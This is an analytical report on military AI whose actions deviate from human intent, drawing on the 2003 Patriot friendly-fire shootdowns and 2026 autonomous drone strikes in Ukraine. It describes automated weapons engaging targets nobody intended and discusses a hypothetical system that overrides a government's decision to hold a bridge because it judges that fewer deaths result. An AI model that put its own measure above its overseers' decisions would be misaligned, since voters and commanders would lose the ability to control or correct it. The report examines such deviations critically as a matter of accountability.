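# Military AI that departs from human decisions: the risks to democratic accountability and strategic stability

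## What counts as a deviation, and what it can harm

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer weapons towards them and advise the people who decide whether to attack. Navies have for decades used guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor choosing the target. Newer software sorts sensor data, ranks possible targets and drafts plans. Any of these systems can produce a deviation, which is an action or recommendation by a military system that differs from what the responsible human intended, or would have decided with the same information.

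Deviations can harm democratic accountability and strategic stability in particular. Democratic accountability is the ability of citizens and their representatives to authorise the use of force, learn what their forces did and sanction those responsible. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. A machine that fires on the wrong vehicle may do little damage to either, but it could damage both if it fires near a border when tensions are high and nobody can reconstruct why.

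### The basic terms

The United States published the first detailed national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...", where "engage" means attack. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and home in on targets by itself, but it should attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has already selected.

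Other governments, the Red Cross and campaigners against these weapons use much the same broad definition. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, it covers missiles that home in on radar signals and many loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), as well as the naval guns. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit several categories, depending on the mode they are operating in.

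A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Because a person still gives the order, it seems to fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds it unclear where the Pentagon's categories would put the newest such products, AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row. A recommendation can deviate as badly as a shot can, but it does harm only when somebody accepts it. People do accept bad recommendations without checking them enough, a tendency called automation bias, and they also reject good ones. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that soldiers have both over-trusted and under-trusted automation, depending on how designers presented it and what feedback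 it gave.

The Pentagon's term for the worst kind of deviation is "unintended engagement", which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may fire) and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version mentioned only operators. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the old text also covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the new one covers force "against" them, which might leave out indirect harm, such as damage to a civilian power supply. A Pentagon official told the organisation that the change was meant to broaden the term. The clause about collateral damage remains, which partly answers the concern. The definition is also unclear about cases where the operator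 meant to hit a target and the commander did not. The official's remark suggests that such an engagement would count as unintended, but the wording could also mean that both must have lacked the intention.

"Unintended engagement" is a narrower term than "deviation". A system that holds fire when its commander would have fired, or leaves a real target off a list, has deviated without engaging anything. The Department of Defense's stated goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero, and it adds that reducing them does not mean never engaging targets.

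Commander's intent is the oldest of these ideas. The Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent* describes it as the commander's "clear and concise personal expression of the purpose of the operation", which guides subordinates when they have no specific orders. How long and detailed it needs to be depends on how well the commander and subordinates know one another and how much experience they share. A sentence may be enough for officers who have served together for years. Software has no such history with the commander, so somebody has to write down what those officers can infer.

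### Whose decision is the standard

"The responsible human" could mean the operator who launched the weapon, the commander who approved the attack or the elected government that ordered the campaign. It could also mean a "reasonable commander", an imagined officer of ordinary competence to whom a court compares the real commander.

Tan describes a case in which the answers differ. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear from the Pentagon's text whether the swarm may now hunt them one at a time, because the formation was a specific target group when the commander approved the strike but no longer exists. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is accountable.

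Suppose the operator wanted the tanks destroyed and would gladly have the swarm chase them. The commander approved the strike to keep the formation from reaching a bridge and, now that the formation has broken up, would rather save the drones. The government is negotiating a ceasefire and has told the army to stay out of the town where half the tanks are hiding. A reasonable commander, knowing only what the brigade knew, might allow the chase across open fields but insist on a second look before any drone flew between houses. If the swarm destroys every tank, the operator will consider it a success, but the commander will have lost some drones to no purpose and the government may have lost the ceasefire.

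The law of armed conflict tends to use a "reasonable commander" standard. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces this standard to the Hostages Case, a war-crimes trial that produced the Rendulic Rule. Under that rule, courts should judge people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot overhead usually cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot.

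This works because each person has a single point of view. In the swarm case, the information is spread across several places. A drone's camera may record a bus parked among the tanks while nobody at headquarters is looking at the picture. Whether the bus was part of the information reasonably available to the commander could be argued either way. The answer determines whether the swarm deviated from what the commander "would have decided with the same information" or whether no commander ever had that information.

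Different purposes need different standards. Engineers who test a weapon need to know what its commander wanted, since that is what they can write into a test. A court needs to know what a reasonable commander would have wanted. For citizens' control of war, the government's decision matters most, because the government is the only one of the four that voters can remove. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement mentions commanders and operators but not the government. A military can therefore report truthfully that a system did what its operator intended, even if the result wrecked the government's policy.

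### Four sources of deviation

The Department of Defense lists causes of "failure" that range from coding errors and broken communications to jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Sorting these causes by what went wrong is useful because the remedies differ.

Malfunction is the simplest kind of deviation. A part breaks, a data link drops or a programming error causes a fault, and the system does not work as designed. Investigators can usually recognise a malfunction afterwards by comparing what the system did with its design.

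A system can also deviate while working exactly as built, because the instruction failed to capture what the commander meant. Browne and Bailey discuss this as a problem of alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Their example is a loitering munition, which must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. A human gunner who hears of a ceasefire on the radio can stop firing without an amended order, but the munition is bound only by the limits that someone has entered.

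Deviations can also arise because most modern AI learns from examples, and its performance can collapse in situations unlike them. A vision system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in jungle, and one that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog. Browne and Bailey stress that it is hard to know in advance where a system's competence ends. A system can pass a prototype trial in realistic conditions and then fail on the first input outside its training. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a calmer view of such errors, arguing that if commanders know an anti-tank weapon can mistake a bulldozer for a tank, the fault for such an attack lies with whoever used the weapon near a building site. That seems right for simple weapons with known blind spots, but it is less reassuring for neural networks, whose blind spots are often discovered only when the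 network fails.

The last source of deviation is interaction with other machines, each of which may work properly by itself. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that no human mind could fully comprehend the conditions that arise when software components interact, and that nobody could test the system realistically before a war. He was describing components that one side had designed to work together. In battle, they also interact with the opponent's machines, and nobody has designed the combined system. The Department of Defense now requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", a sensible requirement but an awkward one to meet, because testers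 must look for problems they have not thought of.

An enemy can provoke all four. It can cause malfunctions by jamming, exploit an instruction that is too literal, hide vehicles under shapes absent from the training data, or induce one automated system to set off another. This makes military AI very different from commercial AI such as delivery robots, which seldom meet obstacles that someone has deliberately put in their way.

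### Why intent is hard to specify

Lindsay gives a reason to doubt that writing better instructions will do much to prevent deviations caused by badly captured ones. He borrows a model from economics that divides decisions into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means ranking the possible outcomes by preference. A forecasting program can give the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much the walker minds getting wet. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and settled judgment become more valuable, because predictions are no use without them.

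In commerce, institutions supply both good data and clear judgment. Shared standards, enforceable contracts and stable markets produce plenty of comparable data, and a company can usually agree on what it wants. A ride-sharing firm, for example, wants short routes and correct bills. Both are much scarcer in war. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy works to make the data misleading. Judgment is the more serious problem, because branches of an army disagree about strategy, political factions disagree about the war's aims and the terms for ending it, and interest groups disagree about which targets are legitimate. War colleges teach officers to set clear goals, but Lindsay writes that "goals are ambiguous, contested, and evolving". An instruction can fail to capture what the commander meant because the commander, the ministry and the cabinet never agreed on what they meant.

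Parts of this argument are out of date. The article treats AI as a tool for statistical prediction and calls anything more general science fiction, but military suppliers now offer agents that plan and execute multi-step actions. The point about goals still holds. A more capable machine might infer better than an older one what a given officer wants, but it cannot find an agreed purpose where the officer's superiors have none. Lindsay also accepts that military automation works where organisations have stable solutions to well-defined problems. Shooting down a missile on its way to a ship is one such problem. The difficulty grows with the ambition of the task, because "destroy anything approaching at this speed on this heading" is a nearly complete instruction, while "protect the force" leaves almost everything unspecified.

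### From the voter to the weapon

Voters in a democracy influence the choice of military targets only indirectly, by electing a legislature and, directly or through it, a government. The government sets the purpose of a war, commanders turn that purpose into orders, and operators carry the orders out. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, states that all operations exist to achieve "the political purpose set by national authorities".

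Each link needs certain things to control the next. Voters need to know roughly what their forces did and whom to blame for it, before the next election if possible. Legislators need facts they can check without relying on the government's word, and the power to withhold money or change the law. Ministers need military advice they can understand well enough to challenge, and some assurance that the limits they set reach the field. A commander needs subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and report honestly when it goes wrong. The operator, as the last link, must be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do, see what it is doing and stop it in time.

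Armies have long let subordinates depart from plans without breaking this chain. Under what the U.S. Army calls mission command, which it traces to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, superiors state the intent, and subordinates choose the means and depart from the plan when events overtake it. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, and the commander answers for them, because a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility. If a machine takes the subordinate's place, the commander still answers for the result, but the machine does not answer to the commander. It cannot be court-martialed or passed over for promotion. Lawyers worry that this opens a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly or legally answer because a machine made the decisive choice.

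In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Risa Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers know and what the civilians above them can find out. Officials and members of Congress will need technical training to question the military's arguments, and officers may find it easy to avoid responsibility by citing an output that nobody can explain. She also foresees AI replacing whole levels of command. The commander of a carrier group might one day simply tell an AI system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the junior commanders who now coordinate the defence and who can object to orders or testify about them later. Brooks was forecasting and offers no case in which oversight failed this way, but the mechanism is plausible and secrecy would make the problem worse. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls opaque AI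 inside secret national security institutions a "double black box".

Vague language also weakens the chain. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon has not made clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate, since US diplomats explained in 2016, according to Tan, that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. That is a fair point about weapons, but it gives legislators very little basis for holding anyone accountable.

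### Unwanted escalation

Strategic stability depends on each rival government believing that the other has no plan to attack and little to gain by striking first. A crisis can still grow into a war that neither side wants, through accidental or inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction that launches a missile. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses one of its opponent's red lines.

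Deviations can contribute to both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental if, for example, an autonomous weapon attacks a patrol across a border by mistake. It is inadvertent if a human deliberately approves a strike without intending the escalation that follows. For example, a commander might approve a decision-support system's proposal to strike a radar station when neither the software's output nor the commander's briefing mentions that the enemy relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. The worry is old. Lindsay quotes a Reagan-era analyst who wrote of "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD.

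If an AI-controlled weapon fires without an order, the opponent sees only the explosion and must infer, under time pressure, whether an order or a fault caused it. The government that fielded the weapon will want to say that it was a mistake, but to be believed it must be able to show how the mistake happened. Accountability at home and stability abroad both depend on this ability, since a state that cannot reconstruct for its own legislature why a weapon fired is unlikely to persuade a frightened rival.

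### Whether deviation can be an improvement

There is a serious case against using human decisions as the standard for deviation, as this section has done so far. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos grants that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Had such a system blocked the order, it would have protected the Rangers by deviating from the responsible human's decision.

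Ramos had elite troops, air support and working radios. Most soldiers have less, and they are tired and frightened too. If machines made fewer such mistakes, insisting on human decisions would mean more deaths for the sake of a principle. The US research organisation CNA (2018) concluded that international talks should focus on the outcome, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements, rather than on the process, meaning human control. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the law has never required perfection. Soldiers must spare an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, which does not require reading minds, and machines can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller similarly argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier.

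*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that critics don't need any such ideal. The laws of war developed around human capacities and limits, so the law, though flawed, at least fits flawed people. It may not fit a machine with different flaws. Ramos's story provides a second answer. He immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility. His superiors could question him, and he could explain what he had heard and seen and why he believed it.

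That answer matters because anyone who wants to judge weapons by outcomes must count inadvertent engagements, which means establishing after each strike who was hit and whether anyone meant to hit them. Investigators can establish this only if people can testify to what they intended. The answer does not show that human control saves lives, and a wounded Ranger might reasonably prefer a machine that did not shoot him to a lieutenant who admitted the mistake. A software fault can also do harm on a larger scale, because it is present in every copy until somebody finds it, whereas Ramos's error was confined to one ridge.

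The Khowst case also shows that the two halves of the definition of a deviation can conflict. Ramos decided to fire on that location, but he did not intend to wound Rangers. A machine that withheld fire would have departed from his decision but served his intent, much as a good subordinate is expected to do under mission command. Few critics of autonomous weapons would object to that. A harder case is a machine that departs from the intent itself because the result is better by some measure. For example, it might give up a bridge that the government had decided to hold, because fewer people would die. Voters can remove a government that values the bridge too highly, but they have no comparable way to remove the measure the machine uses.

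## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Both were unintended engagements in the Pentagon's sense, because nobody meant to attack a friendly aircraft. Soldiers were operating the batteries in both cases.

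John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely.

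### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were descending towards their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

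According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the event. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, as Scharre notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), so a person authorised the shot.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace picture and reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered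 missiles from around the world, not just the Iraqi threat, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A single faulty transponder weakened all three of the safeguards that failed: the computer's classification, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the human crew. Scharre counts these safeguards as independent, but the computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the crew had little to go on except the computer's symbol and the same missing reply.

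### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second check before any launch. That precaution contributed to the next accident. Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In *Blue On Blue*, Robert Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with Echo Battery's battalion, used Army sources to reconstruct what the battery saw. Its screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. Other batteries appeared to be tracking it too.

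According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. An operator could have opened a display showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or a plane, but Riggs's sources said the Patriots had launched before anyone could check. Hawley believes that radar interference had produced a false track and that the interceptor's seeker, with no Iraqi missile to find, picked up White's jet.

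US Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary said that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile, that each one's reports had made the others more confident, and that the command post had ordered two missiles launched. In that account an officer decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's an officer gave a preparatory order and the system fired because of its settings. Riggs's sources support Hawley on the wording of the order. Better evidence may not exist, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

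About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 in White's flight also appeared as a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screens. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but because they were farther back, they had time to examine the flight data, and they held their fire.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

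Hawley found that the software had confused one kind of target with another in a series of earlier tests. Developers never fully fixed this, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills", and Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", an extreme case of automation bias. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Hawley puts most of the blame on the designers, trainers and commanders who made these decisions years earlier. He had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had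 predicted everything.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The main identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

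The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but they fired on only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements killed friendly aircrew. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a classifier can be right almost every time and still raise many of its alarms over friendly aircraft.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the airspace. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so a ban on attacking aircraft would not have stopped them. It is harder to dispute Coyle's other point, that the system needed much tighter rules of engagement if it could not tell a plane from a missile.

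### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. US officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and how the US Army ran it.

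A junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament of the findings in a written statement the same day, 14 May 2004. He mentioned the transponder, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement, but not the crew's training or the missing communications equipment. Members could find those in the summary, which the ministry placed in the House of Commons Library. The inquiry took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks, partly because American technical data came in a format that British systems could not use, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* (2007). The committee also recorded that the ministry had kept the families informed throughout.

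BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that the coroner, Andrew Walker, was blunter at the 2006 inquest, calling the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticising the placement of the battery so close to a busy flight path and finding its crew inadequately trained. Walker had no authority over the army that had trained the crew.

White's family waited 20 months for a summary of the American investigation, and the summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. An Army board had recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either. He complained to Riggs that nobody had warned pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly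 aircraft as missiles.

People well above the crews were responsible for that failure. They had written the criteria, cut the training and left the IFF unrepaired, and a determined legislature could have asked who they were, so the deaths did not leave a true responsibility gap. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2003 about slow progress in telling friend from foe, but the published decisions on discipline dealt only with the soldiers involved in the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret.

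### One flaw in every copy

Scharre, then at the think tank CNAS, uses the shootdowns to argue that autonomous weapons carry a distinctive operational risk. He defines risk as the probability that a system will behave in ways its operator did not intend, and the damage it could do before someone corrects it. That damage depends on the warhead, the range, the ammunition and the delay before a human can step in. He imagines several radar-hunting weapons with the same faulty target-recognition software. A homing missile that flies towards a known radar for under five minutes could hit a wrong target near it. A loitering munition, which searches a wide area for over two and a half hours, could hit one wrong target anywhere in that area. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

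To assess the probability of an accident, Scharre uses Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody predicted. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaky seal led within 13 seconds to a cascade of failures and automatic responses, and operators took more than two hours to discover that a valve had stuck open. Perrow concludes that such accidents are rare but inevitable if a system is used enough.

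The Patriot deaths fit Perrow's theory imperfectly, because people had foreseen so much. Hawley thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not when or how often they will occur. The coroner was probably right that the Tornado's loss was avoidable. But a precaution against repeating that accident helped cause the second one, as one would expect from Perrow's theory.

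Scharre also points out that copies of the same software share the same flaws, while human errors tend to differ from person to person. Suppose that a thousand operators each handle one engagement a day and that each has an independent 2% chance of getting it wrong. They will make about 20 errors a day, and more than 30 on only about one day in 80. Now suppose they are replaced by a thousand copies of a program that works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and gets every engagement wrong on the other. The copies will average 10 errors a day, half the human rate, but will make 1,000 on the bad day. If each day carries the same 1% risk, there is a 74% chance that a 30-day war will end before a bad day comes, leaving the government to believe the weapon is flawless.

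A government can in principle explain 20 errors a day. Each error has its own operator, who can testify, and the total is steady enough for legislators to judge whether they can tolerate it. After the bad day, ministers must explain 1,000 errors with a common cause that their engineers may not yet have found. They may have to answer to a neighbouring state as well as to their own legislature.

Halting the system quickly limits the damage. If the engagements are spread evenly over the day and somebody halts every copy after an hour, the bad day produces about 42 errors instead of 1,000. But somebody has to notice the errors first, and Echo Battery's crew was at first euphoric because its screens showed a destroyed ballistic missile. Halting every copy also leaves the army without the weapon. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission,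 even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Software seldom fails on every input, and human errors are not independent when an army has taught all its crews to trust the same machine. Agreement between machines can also mislead operators. If Central Command's account is right, two batteries of the same design reinforced each other's mistake. Alpha Battery's officers saw a similar false symbol and doubted it, which is the kind of human variation Scharre wants to preserve.

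### The fixes and the longer record

Both shootdowns led to changes. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to firing decisions and teaching crews to question its classifications. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems. The Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged that it had certainly or probably stopped all nine it engaged.

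CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces US use of supervised defensive systems like the Patriot back to the 1980s, when the Navy introduced its Aegis system for ships. In Afghanistan, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and most of those mistakes were human. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the paper, this happened because the ship's commanders had more information than they could handle, and better automation might have prevented it.

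This is a good reason to keep such systems, but it isn't evidence that the Army has solved the Patriot's problems. Errors like those of 2003 recurred in a 2006 test of the updated software, and Hawley reported in 2017 that they still appeared, particularly when a test departed from its script. Other supervised defences also make mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, although nobody died (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025).

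Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because people cannot keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. But he wants crews expert enough to know when to doubt it. In 2017 the Army was still moving Patriot operators to other jobs before they gained that expertise.

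## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time to question what their screens showed, but they could have held fire. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian investigators, it had no radio link to an operator, so nobody could have called it back, and its software was supposed to pick the exact point of impact.

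Most public information about the strike traces back to a New York Times article of 24 August. The reporters relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, so the evidence comes from one side of the war.

### The strike of 6 July

The Molniya ("lightning") is a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone. Earlier versions had an antenna so that an operator could steer them. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian defence adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, as saying that a new one that struck a Ukrainian facility had "only a camera and a computer" on board. By 3 July, Russia was flying large numbers of AI-controlled Molniyas over the Zaporizhzhia region, according to *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026). Ukrainian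 officials believe the trials there began in May.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the American article, describes how investigators think the weapon works. Before launch, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. The onboard computer can keep the drone on course by comparing stored images of the terrain with the camera's view. As the drone gets close, image-recognition software looks for the kinds of object its developers trained it to find, such as propane tanks, and steers the drone toward one of them.

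On 6 July about six of these drones flew together towards a petrol station without transmitting radio signals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that one failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

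### What the wreckage establishes

The evidence about the hardware is strong. Some of the drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two wrecks. The reporters photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin. This module is made for robots and machine vision and costs a few hundred dollars. A pilot has no obvious way to steer a drone without an antenna or a radio signal, so it is reasonable to conclude that nobody was flying these aircraft.

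The evidence that the drones selected targets is their code. The modules weren't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read them, and the experts say the code showed which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack. Terrain images alone don't show target selection, because a Molniya could use them as cruise missiles have used stored maps for decades, matching them against the ground below to reach a point that a human picked in advance.

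The experts have good evidence of what the software could do, but they are inferring what it did on 6 July. The fatal drone hit a wall before it reached any target. It may have been steering for a propane tank, or it may still have been navigating towards the station and not yet have started the recognition stage. Investigators say they also examined this drone's wreckage, but Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show it.

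Some later accounts dropped this uncertainty. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) states as fact that the drone "determined targets on its own". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that human operators programmed it to destroy the propane tanks, whereas in Meduza's and The Insider's versions the operators chose only the station. This difference affects who is to blame, because if a person entered "propane tanks at this station" into the mission plan, the software had much less to choose.

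Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The claim cannot be extended to drones in general, because a Ukrainian manufacturer had already described an earlier attack by Ukraine.

### Bakhmut and Crimea

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies technology for them, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line in an autonomous mode, to find and attack whatever was in a chosen area. The drones had no data link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones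 flew over afterwards, and their operators concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. It comes from one businessman who sells drones, speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. The deaths were inferred from what was seen on later flights, in a place where artillery and other drones were also killing people. But telling the story carried some risk for him, since Ukraine bans its drones from making the final choice of a human target autonomously. Officials at the same event said the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers. If the ban already applied in 2024, somebody either broke it or authorised an exception, and Ukrainian voters learned of it only two years later, from a drone maker.

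Weapons that could have done this existed earlier. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, lists the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher as drones with a fully autonomous mode, but adds that it is unclear whether either army had used that mode, because a human normally supervised the drones' missions. Kokhanovskyy, by contrast, says that the users deliberately switched on the autonomous mode to kill people.

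One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones fight better with a human in the loop. Ukraine has nevertheless continued testing. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

### Why jamming removes the pilot

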